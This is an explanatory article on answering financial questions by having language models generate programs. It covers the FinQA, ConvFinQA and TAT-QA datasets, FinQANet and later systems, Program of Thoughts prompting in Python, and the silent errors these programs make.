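# Answering financial questions with generated programs: how the method works and why the programs fail

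## From a financial question to an executable program

Financial question answering is the task of answering a question about a company from the documents it publishes, chiefly its annual and quarterly reports. These reports contain tables and text, but much of what an analyst wants from them, such as a growth rate, a margin, or the change between two years, must be calculated after finding the right figures. Since 2021 researchers have built systems in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, writes a *program* instead of stating the result itself. A program is a sequence of calculation steps that a computer runs. The software that runs it is the *interpreter*, and the result the interpreter returns is the answer.

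Generating a program is appealing because computers are very good at arithmetic and language models have often been bad at it. But arithmetic is only part of answering a financial question, and often the easy part.

### One question, worked through

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with a page from the 2006 annual report of Garmin, a maker of satellite navigation devices. The question is how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, "considering the weighted average fair value of options". Garmin pays some employees partly in stock options, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. An option vests when the employee becomes entitled to use it. Its fair value is what Garmin estimates it is worth on the day it is granted.

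The page does not give the number of shares that vested. It does have a table, one row of which gives the weighted average fair value of the options that Garmin granted in each year:

| Year of grant | Average fair value per option |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $7.28 |
| 2005 | $9.48 |
| 2006 | $20.01 |

A sentence below the table gives the total fair value of the shares that vested: $9,413 in 2006, $8,249 in 2005 and $6,418 in 2004. A total value divided by a value per share is a number of shares, so the program does that division for each year and then subtracts:

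`divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)`

| Step | Calculation | Result | Name in later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,413 ÷ 20.01 | 470.4 | #0 |
| 2 | 8,249 ÷ 9.48 | 870.1 | #1 |
| 3 | #0 − #1 | −399.7 | #2 |

The tokens #0 and #1 are *step references*, which stand for the results of earlier steps, numbered from zero. The program is written in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), which permits only a small set of operations. FinQA's DSL has ten operations, including the ones above.

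The result is −399.7, but −399.7 what? The sentence about vested shares has a dollar sign and no unit, and the very next sentence of the report is in millions. The explanation is many pages earlier, where Garmin heads its notes "In Thousands, Except Share and Per Share Information". So $9,413 means $9.413 million, while $20.01 is just $20.01, and the quotient counts thousands of shares. About 399,700 fewer shares vested in 2006 than in 2005, if the method is right. (Employees held about 2.6 million exercisable options at the end of 2006, next to which 470 newly vested shares would be an oddly small number.)

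A fourth step, `multiply(#2, const_1000)`, would convert the result to individual shares. The 1,000 is a *constant*, a number that the program uses but the report does not print. Constants are common in financial programs. Adding $1.5 billion to $50 million requires a factor of 1,000 to put both in millions, and averaging the values for 2012, 2013 and 2014 requires dividing by 3.

The formula is also questionable. The first division uses $20.01, the value for options Garmin granted in 2006. But Garmin's options normally vest evenly over five years, so most of those that vested in 2006 came from earlier grants, which Garmin had valued at other amounts. Using the 2005 figure of $9.48 instead gives a count of about 993 thousand for 2006, more than twice as many. An accountant might well reject the calculation for reasons that don't appear in the program.

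FinQA nevertheless treats this program as the correct one. The program and answer that a dataset's annotators recorded as correct are called the *gold program* and *gold answer*. Chen and colleagues published theirs in the *FinQA* code repository, where each entry holds the page's text and table, the question, the sentences and table rows that support the answer, the gold program and its result. Each entry also has the program in nested form, without step references, which for Garmin would be `subtract(divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48))`.

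### Three ways to answer it

A language model can also answer the Garmin question without a program. In a *direct answer*, it writes the number, −399.7, with no visible steps. In *written reasoning* (chain of thought, or CoT), it writes out the steps in ordinary language, such as dividing the value vested in 2006, 9,413, by 20.01 per share to get 470.4, and ends with the subtraction. The model still calculates 470.4 itself, by producing the digits as text.

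The third way is the program. It can be in a DSL, or in a general programming language such as Python. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, chose Python. *Program of Thoughts* (PoT) is their name for prompting a model to write its reasoning as Python code, which an interpreter runs. Prompting means giving a model instructions, often with a few worked examples, and no further training. For Garmin the code might be:

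```python
value_vested_2006 = 9413
value_vested_2005 = 8249
value_per_share_2006 = 20.01
value_per_share_2005 = 9.48
shares_vested_2006 = value_vested_2006 / value_per_share_2006
shares_vested_2005 = value_vested_2005 / value_per_share_2005
ans = shares_vested_2006 - shares_vested_2005
```

The variable names are deliberately long to tie each figure to its meaning. This helps readers, and Chen and colleagues argue that it also helps the model.

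| Part of the work | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the figures | model | model | model |
| Choosing the formula | model | model | model |
| Doing the sums | model | model | interpreter |
| Getting the unit right | model | model | model |

Only one row of the table changes. Some systems also use a *retriever* for part of the first job. It picks out the sentences and table rows a question needs, so that the model does not have to read the whole page. The Garmin page has four other rows in its table and at least ten more sentences, most of them irrelevant. A retriever works the same way whether the model then writes a program or a number, so it does not affect the choice between them.

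*Program of Thoughts Prompting* gives three reasons for having an interpreter do the arithmetic: language models miscalculate, especially with large numbers; they cannot solve complicated equations; and they are very inefficient at repeating a step many times. Chen and colleagues illustrate the last point with a calculation. A model that gets each addition right 90 percent of the time gets a chain of 50 additions right less than 1 percent of the time, since 0.9 to the 50th power is about 0.005. At that rate, the three steps of the Garmin program would all come out right about 73 percent of the time, while an interpreter would not accumulate such errors.

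The first of those reasons matters most in finance, where a typical calculation takes a few steps but the figures run to millions. It could stop applying as models improve, because how much an interpreter adds depends on how often the model would otherwise miscalculate. The argument dates from 2022 and needs testing again on *reasoning models*, language models trained to produce long reasoning before they answer.

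The other benefit is that programs are easier to check, however well models calculate. Readers can follow written reasoning too, but a written step can describe the right division and then state the wrong quotient, so the reader has to redo the calculation. A program's steps are the calculation, so anyone who doubts the 20.01 can trace it to the table, replace it and run the program again. FinQA includes gold programs for a related reason. Chen and colleagues point out that financial work demands more explainability and transparency than the general-knowledge questions of earlier datasets.

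### What the interpreter does not catch

An interpreter will run any program that follows the rules of the language, even if the answer is wrong. If a model takes the 2004 value of $7.28 instead of the 2005 value of $9.48, the second step becomes 8,249 ÷ 7.28, or 1,133.1, and the answer becomes −662.7. This is a *value grounding error*, in which the calculation is right but uses the wrong figure from the report. If the last step is `subtract(#1, #0)`, the answer is +399.7 instead of −399.7, which turns a fall into a rise. This is a *logic error*, in which the figures are right but the formula or the order of steps is wrong. *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, by Chen and colleagues, uses these two categories to sort failed programs.

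A *scale error* gives the result in the wrong unit, as when a system reports the Garmin answer as 399.7 shares instead of 399.7 thousand, or gives 0.05 when the answer should be expressed as 5 percent. Many scale errors could also count as logic errors, since the program lacks a conversion step, but they are worth separating because the digits often look right.

In all these cases the interpreter returns a number without reporting an error, so each is a *silent error*. A program that has a missing bracket or divides by zero is much less of a problem, because it stops with an error message and someone can try again. The result of a silent error looks like a correct answer. It may be more convincing than a wrong number in a paragraph of prose, since people tend to trust what a computer has calculated.

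### The datasets

Three collections of questions recur in the research on this method.

FinQA contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages from the earnings reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Finance professionals wrote the questions and the gold programs. The reports date from 1999 to 2019, and each page has at most one table, with a simple layout. About 62 percent of the questions need only the table, 23 percent only the text and 14 percent both. Of the programs, 59 percent have one step, 33 percent have two, and 8 percent have three or more. Division is the most common operation, at 45 percent, because much of financial analysis consists of ratios. The Garmin question is harder than the typical one because it takes three steps and needs both the table and the text. The dataset has 6,251 questions for training models, 883 for tuning them and 1,147 for testing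 them.

In *ConvFinQA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) turned FinQA into conversations. They split its programs into single steps and had finance experts write a question for each step, sometimes adding a turn that only asks for a number from the report. The dataset has 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, about 35 percent of which only ask for a number on the page. One conversation asks for a company's share-based compensation cost in 2010 (18.1), the income tax benefit (−6.3), the sum of the two (11.8), "that sum in 2009" (9.4), and the change between the years (2.4). The fourth question can't be understood alone, and the fifth needs a three-step program that recalculates both sums. The hard part is knowing which earlier turns still matter, especially in the 1,177 conversations that join two FinQA questions about the same report. In a sample of 200 of these, 65 percent of the second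 halves depended on the first.

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) is slightly older than FinQA and contains 16,552 questions from 182 financial reports. Each question is about a table and at least two accompanying paragraphs. Only about 42 percent of the questions need arithmetic. The others, of a kind mostly absent from FinQA, ask for one or more passages from the report or for a count. Where there is a calculation, the annotators recorded it as an ordinary arithmetic expression, called a derivation, rather than as a DSL program.

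The model must also predict the scale of its answer: none, thousand, million, billion or percent. One question about a Microsoft revenue table asks how much of the 2018 total did not come from devices. The calculation is 110,360 − 5,134 = 105,226, and the scale, million, appears only in the table's header. Another question asks what share of 2019 revenue came from the commercial cloud business. The text gives that revenue as $38.1 billion and the table gives the total as 125,843 million, so a program has to convert the two figures to the same unit to get 30.28 percent. A model can get the scale wrong even when no arithmetic is needed. For example, a system that Zhu and colleagues tested gave a closing share price of 0.22 as 0.22 million.

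### How the answers are marked

FinQA and ConvFinQA use the same two measures. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions on which the program's result matches the gold answer. *Program accuracy* is the share on which the program is mathematically equivalent to the gold program. To test this, FinQA's marking replaces the figures in both programs with symbols and compares the expressions. So these two count as the same:

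`add(a1, a2), add(a3, a4), subtract(#0, #1)`

`add(a4, a3), add(a1, a2), subtract(#1, #0)`

Both equal (a1 + a2) − (a3 + a4). A Garmin program that handles 2005 first and then subtracts in the opposite order would also pass.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measures err in opposite directions. Execution accuracy is too generous because a wrong program sometimes produces the right answer by chance, most easily with the operation `greater`, which returns only yes or no. Program accuracy is too strict because some questions have several correct programs and the dataset records only one. The Garmin question may be one of these, and a program with a more defensible estimate of the value per share would fail both tests. Program accuracy also requires a gold program in the same language, which makes it hard to apply to Python. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* scores only the final answer.

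TAT-QA has its own measures, exact match and F1. Exact match counts the answers identical to the gold answer, and F1 gives partial credit to text answers that overlap with it. For a numerical answer, F1 is zero unless the predicted number times the predicted scale equals the gold value exactly. Zhu and colleagues also changed the standard scoring code, which ignored minus signs, so that a loss no longer matches a profit of the same size.

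## FinQANet: a model trained to write programs in a small language

Chen and colleagues, who built FinQA, also trained a system called FinQANet to answer its questions. A retriever picks three pieces of information from the page, and a *generator*, a neural network, writes a DSL program from them. Both parts learned the task from FinQA's questions, so the choices behind the dataset limit what the system could learn.

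### Building the dataset

The pages come from FinTabNet, an existing collection of earnings reports with labelled tables. Chen and colleagues removed most of the tables that were awkward to calculate with. They limited each page to one table and excluded long catalogues and tables with more than 20 rows, more than two headers or a nested layout. This left 12,719 pages. Where a table had two headers, they merged them.

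Next they used Upwork, a freelancing site, to hire eleven finance professionals in the United States, including certified public accountants and people with MBAs. In an earlier trial, many ordinary crowd workers could not do the task. Annotators could write up to two questions about a page or skip it. They earned about $2 a question, or roughly $35 an hour. The work took eight weeks, and the finished questions cover 2,789 of the pages.

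For each question the annotator also filled in a form with at most five steps. Each step had slots for an operation, its two arguments and the result. An argument could be a number, the name of a table row or the result of an earlier step. The annotator then marked the sentences and table rows that the calculation used.

The form affects what FinQA can measure. People who must answer their own questions in five simple steps will tend to write questions that can be answered that way. So every question in FinQA has an answer in the DSL, which is surely not true of every question an analyst might ask about a company.

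The DSL has these operations:

| Operation | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `add`, `subtract`, `multiply`, `divide`, `exp` (power) | two numbers | number |
| `greater` | two numbers | yes or no |
| `table-max`, `table-min`, `table-sum`, `table-average` | name of a table row | number |

Division makes up 45.29 percent of the operations in the gold programs, followed by subtraction at 28.20 percent, addition at 14.98 percent, and multiplication at 5.82 percent. The other six operations together make up less than 6 percent. Since most programs have a single step, many just divide one number on the page by another. Percentage change, which is common in financial analysis, takes two steps: `subtract(new, old), divide(#0, old)`.

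The DSL also has a fixed set of constants. The appendix that defines the operations does not list them, but published FinQA programs use 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, written `const_1`, `const_2` and so on. *APOLLO* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. A report's text puts total debt at $4.7 billion, and its table lists long-term debt of 3,794 in millions. The question is what share of the total was long-term. The gold program is `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)`, which gives 0.81. A program that needs a number found neither on the page nor among the constants must compute it from other numbers in an extra step.

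### Picking three facts

The average page has 24 sentences and a six-row table, or 688 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), and the longest has 2,679 tokens. Such pages were too long for the language models Chen and colleagues wanted to use, so FinQANet first selects a few facts from the page, each a sentence or a table row.

FinQANet uses a template to turn table rows into sentences so that a language model can treat them like the rest of the text. The Garmin row with the fair values becomes something like "the weighted average fair value of options granted of 2006 is $20.01", followed by the same phrase for 2005 and 2004. The English is clumsy, but each number is now in the same phrase as its row name and year.

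A classifier then takes the question joined to one fact at a time and scores how likely that fact is to be needed. The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. FinQANet keeps the three highest-scoring facts and puts them back in the order they appear on the page.

The three facts include 89.66 percent of the supporting facts annotators marked. Keeping five would raise this to 93.63 percent, but Chen and colleagues found that longer inputs made the generator less accurate. More facts give it more numbers to confuse with the right ones. TF-IDF, a simpler method that matches words and gives rarer ones more weight, finds only 82.91 percent even when it keeps five.

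Three facts are enough for most questions, since 46.30 percent need one and 42.63 percent need two. If a question needs four or more, the limit of three always leaves out at least one.

### Writing the program one token at a time

The generator starts with an *encoder*, which reads the question and the three facts and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In the best version of FinQANet, the encoder is RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT. The words of the DSL, the constants and the step references also have vectors, which start out random and are learned during training.

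All of these vectors together form a list of everything that the program could contain. A second network, the *decoder*, picks from the list one token at a time. It is an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence in order and carries a memory forward. At each position $T$ it combines its memory $h_T$ with a weighted summary of the input, $att_p$, and a weighted summary of the program so far, $att_h$:

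$$c_T = W_c[att_p; att_h; h_T]$$

Here $W_c$ is a matrix that the network learns, and the brackets join the three vectors end to end. The decoder then compares $c_T$ with the vector of every candidate token and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$w_T = \mathrm{softmax}(H'_T \cdot c_T)$$

$H'_T$ is the list of candidate vectors, adjusted at each position according to the parts of the input most relevant there. The model adds the token with the highest probability to the program.

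The Garmin program has thirteen tokens, because each of its three steps takes four (the operation with its opening bracket, two arguments and a closing bracket) and an end marker follows the last step. They come from four places:

| Tokens | Source |
|---|---|
| `divide(`, `subtract(`, `)`, end marker | the DSL |
| 9413, 8249 | the sentence about vested shares |
| 20.01, 9.48 | the table row of fair values |
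| `#0`, `#1` | earlier steps of the program |

The decoder copies each figure whole instead of generating it digit by digit, so it cannot turn 9,413 into 9,431, though it can still copy the wrong figure.

FinQANet uses *masks* to rule out every token that would break the grammar at the current position. For example, only an argument can follow `divide(`, and only a closing bracket can follow the second argument. Without masks, the decoder could write an operation where an argument should go. Every program that FinQANet produces is therefore well formed.

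A step reference such as `#0` means something different in every program, so each time the decoder finishes a step, it replaces the vector for that step's reference with a new one. It computes the new vector from the same inputs as $c_T$ but with a different learned matrix. This vector represents what the step did but does not contain the result. While FinQANet writes the third step of the Garmin program, it has no access to 470.4 or 870.1, because the interpreter calculates those numbers only after the program is complete. A person with a calculator would see these numbers and might notice if one looked absurd.

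To train the generator, Chen and colleagues gave it the facts the retriever had picked, plus any supporting facts the retriever had missed, and adjusted the network to make the gold program more probable.

### Results

FinQANet's best version reached 61.24 percent execution accuracy and 58.86 percent program accuracy on the 1,147 test questions. Finance professionals reached about 91 percent. Chen and colleagues also ran several other systems, most of them with the same retriever:

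| System | Execution accuracy (%) | Program accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: divide the first number in one matching sentence by the first in another | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| FinQANet's design, but writing the number directly | 0.30 | not applicable |
| Network without a pre-trained language model | 19.71 | 18.38 |
| Longformer, reading the whole page without a retriever | 21.90 | 20.48 |
| NeRd, writing nested programs without step references | 48.57 | 46.76 |
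| FinQANet with BERT-base | 50.00 | 48.00 |
| FinQANet with RoBERTa-large | 61.24 | 58.86 |
| FinQANet with RoBERTa-large, given the correct facts | 70.00 | 68.76 |

The choice of language model made a bigger difference than the form of the program. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large added 11 points, while step references added only 1.4 points over NeRd, an earlier system that writes nested programs. Chen and colleagues read the comparison with NeRd as evidence that the generator benefits from learning the logical structure of a program. They may be right, but a difference of about 16 questions is thin evidence.

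The last row gives accuracy with perfect retrieval, which isolates the generator's errors. Accuracy rises by almost nine points, but the generator still gets 30 percent of questions wrong when it has exactly the facts it needs. Better retrieval alone could not bring FinQANet close to the professionals' accuracy.

The introduction to *FinQA* and some later comparisons give a higher figure, 65.05 percent. This figure predates May 2022, when Chen and colleagues corrected an error in their code. The code that turned table rows into sentences used a different format from the dataset, which apparently let the retriever recognise the supporting rows by their format. Sun and colleagues put the retriever's inflated recall at about 95 percent for the top three facts. The results table in *FinQA* gives the corrected figure, 61.24 percent.

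### What the 0.30 percent means

The network answered 61.24 percent of questions correctly when it generated a program, but only 0.30 percent, or three or four out of 1,147, when it generated the number directly. The second result was worse than that of the fixed rule that always divides. Chen and colleagues concluded that generating programs is necessary.

Generating programs worked better than answering directly for a network like FinQANet, but this result is weak evidence about modern language models. RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text, which is poor preparation for arithmetic. The direct-answer network then had to learn arithmetic from 6,251 examples that showed the inputs and the final answer but none of the steps between, so its failure is unsurprising.

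Larger models did much better within two years. In *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners*, Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan (2023) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on FinQA questions, putting worked examples in the prompt instead of training it further. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), against roughly 380 million for FinQANet. It answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly when it had the full page and wrote the number directly, 20 percent when it had only the retrieved facts, and 50 percent when it wrote a program for a separate calculator.

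Each of these figures comes from 20 test questions, so one question is worth five percentage points. Still, 20 percent is far from 0.30. Of the direct answers from retrieved facts, 60 percent were within 20 percent of the gold answer, but only 20 percent matched it. For programs, 65 percent were that close and 50 percent matched. Handing the arithmetic to a calculator hardly changed how often GPT-3 got near the gold answer, but it greatly increased how often GPT-3 matched it. That is what one would expect if GPT-3 had often set up the right calculation and then made arithmetic mistakes.

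By 2023 the gap had narrowed further. Sun and colleagues list a score of 68.79 percent for GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, with no training on FinQA and no worked examples in its prompt. FinQANet scored lower, even after training on thousands of gold programs.

### Where accuracy falls

Chen and colleagues broke down the 61.24 percent by type of question:

| Type of question | Execution accuracy (%) | Program accuracy (%) |
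|---|---|---|
| Needs only the table | 67.38 | 64.48 |
| Needs only the text | 54.86 | 53.70 |
| Needs both | 43.80 | 41.61 |
| Program has one step | 67.61 | 65.28 |
| Program has two steps | 59.08 | 56.37 |
| Program has more than two steps | 22.78 | 21.52 |
| Program uses a constant | 43.88 | 39.80 |

Questions that need only the table are the easiest, probably because the template gives all table rows the same form, while a figure can appear anywhere in a sentence. Programs with constants are hard because the retrieved facts may not contain the constant. In the debt example, the generator has to infer the 1,000 from the difference between "billion" in a sentence and "in millions" in a table header. Questions that need both the table and the text probably have this mismatch in units more often than others. The categories overlap, and the breakdown does not show how much of one category's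 low score is due to another.

Compounding errors do not seem to explain why FinQANet does worse on long programs. It gets 67.61 percent of one-step programs right. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, it would get 0.676 × 0.676 = 45.7 percent of two-step programs right. Its actual accuracy on them was 59.08 percent, about 13 points higher.

The same rate predicts 30.9 percent for three steps, 20.9 percent for four and 14.1 percent for five. The observed 22.78 percent, which covers all three lengths, is within that range, so the long programs alone don't rule out a constant rate per step. But no single rate fits all the results. The two-step results imply a rate of 76.9 percent per step, which is well above the score for one-step programs and predicts at least 26.8 percent for programs of three to five steps, more than FinQANet achieved.

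FinQANet with the smaller BERT encoder departs even more clearly from the pattern expected if errors compounded with each step. In *DyRRen*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured its accuracy by program length and found 52.14 percent for one step, 53.55 percent for two and 17.86 percent for more than two. Compounding would have reduced accuracy on two-step programs to 27 percent.

One plausible explanation is that the generator learns the steps of a two-step program together. In a percentage change, the second step divides the first step's result by the old value, which the first step also used. After training on thousands of examples of this pattern, the generator can reproduce both steps, and once it has the two right figures it is unlikely to make another mistake.

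The model has far fewer long programs than short ones to learn from. Zhang and Moshfeghi (2022), in *ELASTIC*, count 4,240 one-step programs, 2,300 two-step programs and only 594 longer ones in the training and development data. They suspect that this shortage is why accuracy drops so sharply on longer programs, and their results on MathQA, a dataset of 37,200 exam-style maths problems with far longer programs, support them. Their system, also called ELASTIC, kept its program accuracy above 80 percent on MathQA for programs of up to eight steps. So a generator of this type can write long programs if it has enough of them to learn from. The comparison isn't perfect, because a MathQA problem is a few sentences long and has no report to search, and long FinQA programs also tend to need more facts than short ones.

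The figure for long programs is also imprecise because the test set has only 84 programs of more than two steps, a number found by subtracting Zhang and Moshfeghi's counts from the totals for the whole dataset. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 32 percent.

### Later systems with the same design

For about two years, researchers tried to improve on FinQANet while keeping its basic design of a trained retriever and a trained generator. Their systems are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which parts of that design limited its performance.

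FinQANet uses the same mechanism to pick operations and arguments, and Zhang and Moshfeghi argued that this lets one mistake lead to another in long programs. The decoder in their model, ELASTIC, has one module that chooses the operation, mainly from the question, and another that chooses the arguments from the whole input. ELASTIC also allows operations with any number of arguments, while FinQA's take at most two.

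ELASTIC's reported execution accuracy was 68.96 percent, against 65.05 percent for FinQANet, but both figures come from the faulty data. When Sun and colleagues reran ELASTIC's code on the corrected data, it scored 62.16 percent. Its lead over FinQANet shrank from 3.91 points to 0.92 points, or about 11 test questions, and its program accuracy was slightly lower than FinQANet's. Separating the modules was meant to help with long programs, but it did not. Even on the faulty data, ELASTIC got 31.78 percent of FinQA programs with three or more steps right, and FinQANet got 31.65 percent.

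DyRRen addressed a different weakness in FinQANet, whose retriever ranks the facts only once, before the generator starts, although different arguments usually come from different facts. DyRRen scores the retrieved facts again for every token it generates. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what portion of a company's maximum exposure to loss came from guarantees in 2017. The correct program is `divide(259, 412)`, with 259 in the guarantees row and 412 in the totals row. DyRRen gave the guarantees row a weight of 0.658 when it generated 259, and the totals row a weight of 0.745 when it generated 412. FinQANet also began with 259, but then took 210, the 2016 figure, from the guarantees row.

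DyRRen scored 63.30 percent, two points above FinQANet. Most of the gain came from a better retriever, which compares the question with each fact token by token and trains on pairs of right and wrong facts. When Li and colleagues removed the re-scoring, accuracy with RoBERTa fell by 0.44 points. When they kept the re-scoring but used FinQANet's retriever, it fell by 2.97 points, to slightly below FinQANet's own result. With the weaker BERT encoder, re-scoring improved accuracy by 1.48 points. Li and colleagues think RoBERTa was already good enough to make some of the re-scoring's help redundant.

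APOLLO improved the retriever by changing the wrong facts used to train it. A retriever is trained on both right and wrong facts, and FinQANet's training picked the wrong ones at random from the page. Many of these contain no numbers, such as a sentence saying that a credit facility has no financial covenants. Learning to reject them is easy but not very useful, since a program's arguments are nearly always numbers from the facts. Sun and colleagues used only wrong facts that contain numbers. With three wrong facts for each right one, this raised top-three recall from 90.37 to 92.02 percent. Choosing the wrong facts that shared the most words with the question instead lowered it to 88.20 percent.

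APOLLO reached 67.99 percent execution accuracy, the largest improvement of the three systems. About one point came from changes to the generator's training, which included rewarding programs that produced the right answer. Without those changes APOLLO scored 66.95 percent, 5.7 points above FinQANet. Better retrieval probably does not explain all of that 5.7-point gain. Perfect retrieval raises FinQANet's recall by about ten points and raised its accuracy by less than nine, and APOLLO's recall was less than three points higher than FinQANet's. Some of the gain must come from other differences in training that the comparison does not isolate.

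| System | Main change | Execution accuracy (%) | Program accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQANet | none | 61.24 | 58.86 |
| ELASTIC, on corrected data | separate modules for operations and arguments | 62.16 | 57.54 |
| DyRRen | new retriever; re-scores facts for each token | 63.30 | 61.29 |
| APOLLO | retriever trained on wrong facts with numbers; new generator training | 67.99 | 65.60 |

Combining several models also gained a few points. Zhang, Zhang and Yu (2022), in *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning*, won a public FinQA competition with three generators that voted on the program. One followed FinQANet's design. Another gave the decoder only the vectors of numbers, not those of ordinary words, and the third replaced the LSTM decoder with a transformer, a newer type. On the competition's private test questions, both alternatives did slightly worse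 than the FinQANet design, which scored 67.79 percent. Together the three scored 71.93 percent, because they made different mistakes. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the competition used a separate set of questions.

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Case-Based Reasoning Approach for Solving Financial Question Answering*, addressed the shortage of examples by giving the generator solved questions to imitate. They attributed 48 percent of the baseline's errors to wrong operations. Their second retriever searches FinQA for questions with similar wording and similar programs, and the generator reads these along with the facts from the page. Kim and Lee found that a larger stock of solved questions helped with multi-step programs. But for about 5 percent of the questions, none of the 100 most similarly worded ones had a program similar enough to use as an example.

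## Program of Thoughts: prompting a language model to write Python

FinQANet and its successors learned to write programs from thousands of gold programs in a small language made only for the dataset. Program of Thoughts (PoT) instead prompts a model that can already write Python because it was trained on a great deal of it. A few examples in the prompt are enough to set the pattern, so the model needs no further training. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, mainly using Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code.

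### The prompt

For a financial question, the prompt combines an instruction, the text of the report page, the table and the question. The table becomes plain text, with a vertical bar between columns, a new line for each row and a dash in each empty cell. For ConvFinQA, the prompt also includes all earlier turns of the conversation. Chen and colleagues do not describe a retriever, so the model has to find the figures it needs in the full page text and table.

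The prompt contains four to eight worked examples, each with a question and a Python program that answers it, followed by the new question. Chen and colleagues wrote programs for 10 to 20 training questions, tried different selections on a small validation set, and kept the best. They used eight examples for TAT-QA, which they considered harder, and fewer for FinQA. Writing these programs takes some human effort, but far less than writing the 6,251 gold programs used to train FinQANet.

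The programs follow the pattern of the Garmin code shown earlier. They assign the figures to named variables, calculate in short steps, and store the result in the variable `ans`, which the system reads after running the code. The model writes the whole program before any of it runs, so, like FinQANet, it cannot check whether an intermediate result is absurd.

### One question in both languages

One FinQA question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares, which are shares promised to employees who are not yet entitled to them, from 2009 to 2010. The table has 762 such shares at the end of May 2009 and 713 a year later, with an average fair value of $42 each on both dates. A PoT program for this question might be:

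```python
shares_2009 = 762
value_per_share_2009 = 42
shares_2010 = 713
value_per_share_2010 = 42
total_value_2009 = shares_2009 * value_per_share_2009
total_value_2010 = shares_2010 * value_per_share_2010
change = total_value_2010 - total_value_2009
ans = change / total_value_2009
```

The last four lines match the four steps of FinQA's gold program:

| DSL step | Python line | Result |
|---|---|---|
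| `multiply(762, 42)` | `total_value_2009 = ...` | 32,004 |
| `multiply(713, 42)` | `total_value_2010 = ...` | 29,946 |
| `subtract(#1, #0)` | `change = ...` | −2,058 |
| `divide(#2, #0)` | `ans = ...` | −0.0643 |

Both programs give a fall of about 6.4 percent, but the first four lines of the Python have no counterpart in the DSL. The DSL program contains the number 42 twice, and a reader has to work through the steps to tell which year each one belongs to. The Python variable names show how the model read the table. The interpreter doesn't check that they match the data, so it would still run the program if `shares_2010` held the 2009 figure.

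### What changes when Python replaces the DSL

Python has loops, conditions, and libraries for harder mathematics, and it lets a program use any constant. Chen and colleagues let programs use SymPy, a library that solves equations, so a model can write the equations for an unknown interest rate and leave the computer to solve them. These features cannot explain a better score on FinQA, because annotators wrote all of its questions to fit the DSL's ten operations.

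Python's familiarity to language models is a more likely advantage. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *PAL* (program-aided language models), pointing out that models trained on Python are far more common than models trained on any special-purpose language. Their method appeared shortly before PoT and is hard to distinguish from it. Its prompts also pair questions with Python programs that have meaningful variable names, sometimes with comments in ordinary language between the lines. They tested PAL on 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, none of them financial.

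PAL and PoT score almost the same on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, at 72.0 and 71.6 percent. PoT is about six points ahead on SVAMP, another set of maths problems. Gao and colleagues note that PoT used examples chosen for each benchmark while PAL mostly reused examples from earlier work, so the prompts may account for the difference.

Switching to Python also loses some guarantees. FinQANet's masks made every program well formed, but a prompted model can write code that crashes. Even in the PoT prompts, two of the nine GSM8K programs that Chen and colleagues print as worked examples would stop with an error, one of them because it defines `numb_of_chickens` and then uses `num_of_chickens`. A crash at least shows that something went wrong. FinQANet also copied each figure whole from the page, while a prompted model writes figures out as text and could miscopy or invent one, which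 is harder to notice.

The other problem is that running generated code is risky. A program could delete files, so Chen and colleagues allowed programs to import only a fixed set of modules. They concede that such a broad restriction might limit the method on other tasks. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, Tan, Seng and colleagues (2025) of American Express add that a company could have an employee check each program first, but this would slow its work down. A DSL interpreter avoids the risk because it can only do arithmetic.

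### Results on the financial datasets

| Model and method | FinQA (%) | ConvFinQA (%) | TAT-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, direct answer | 14.4 | 29.1 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3, written reasoning | 26.1 | 37.4 | 42.5 |
| Codex, direct answer | 25.6 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Codex, written reasoning | 40.4 | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| Codex, program | 64.5 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 58.2 | not reported | not reported |
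| GPT-4, program | 74.0 | not reported | not reported |

Programs beat written reasoning by 24.1 points on FinQA, even though the scoring there allowed written reasoning small rounding errors. The gain was 19.0 points on ConvFinQA and 7.6 on TAT-QA. Given a few examples, Codex came within five points of the best trained system that Chen and colleagues list for each dataset. On FinQA it outscored FinQANet, which got 61.24 percent.

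The gain on TAT-QA is probably small because more than half of the questions are not numerical. Tan and colleagues count 717 numerical questions among the 1,668 TAT-QA questions that Chen and colleagues used. If the whole gain came from those 717, it would be about 18 points on them, close to the gain on ConvFinQA.

Codex and GPT-4 are several generations behind the models in use in 2026. Chen and colleagues first posted their paper in November 2022, before GPT-4 was released, and added its scores to a later version. The gap between programs and written reasoning on FinQA was smaller for GPT-4 than for Codex, at 15.8 points. Sun and colleagues list a score of 68.79 percent for GPT-4 on FinQA, ten points above its score with written reasoning in Chen and colleagues' paper, so the prompt and the marking evidently matter a great deal.

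### Where the gain comes from

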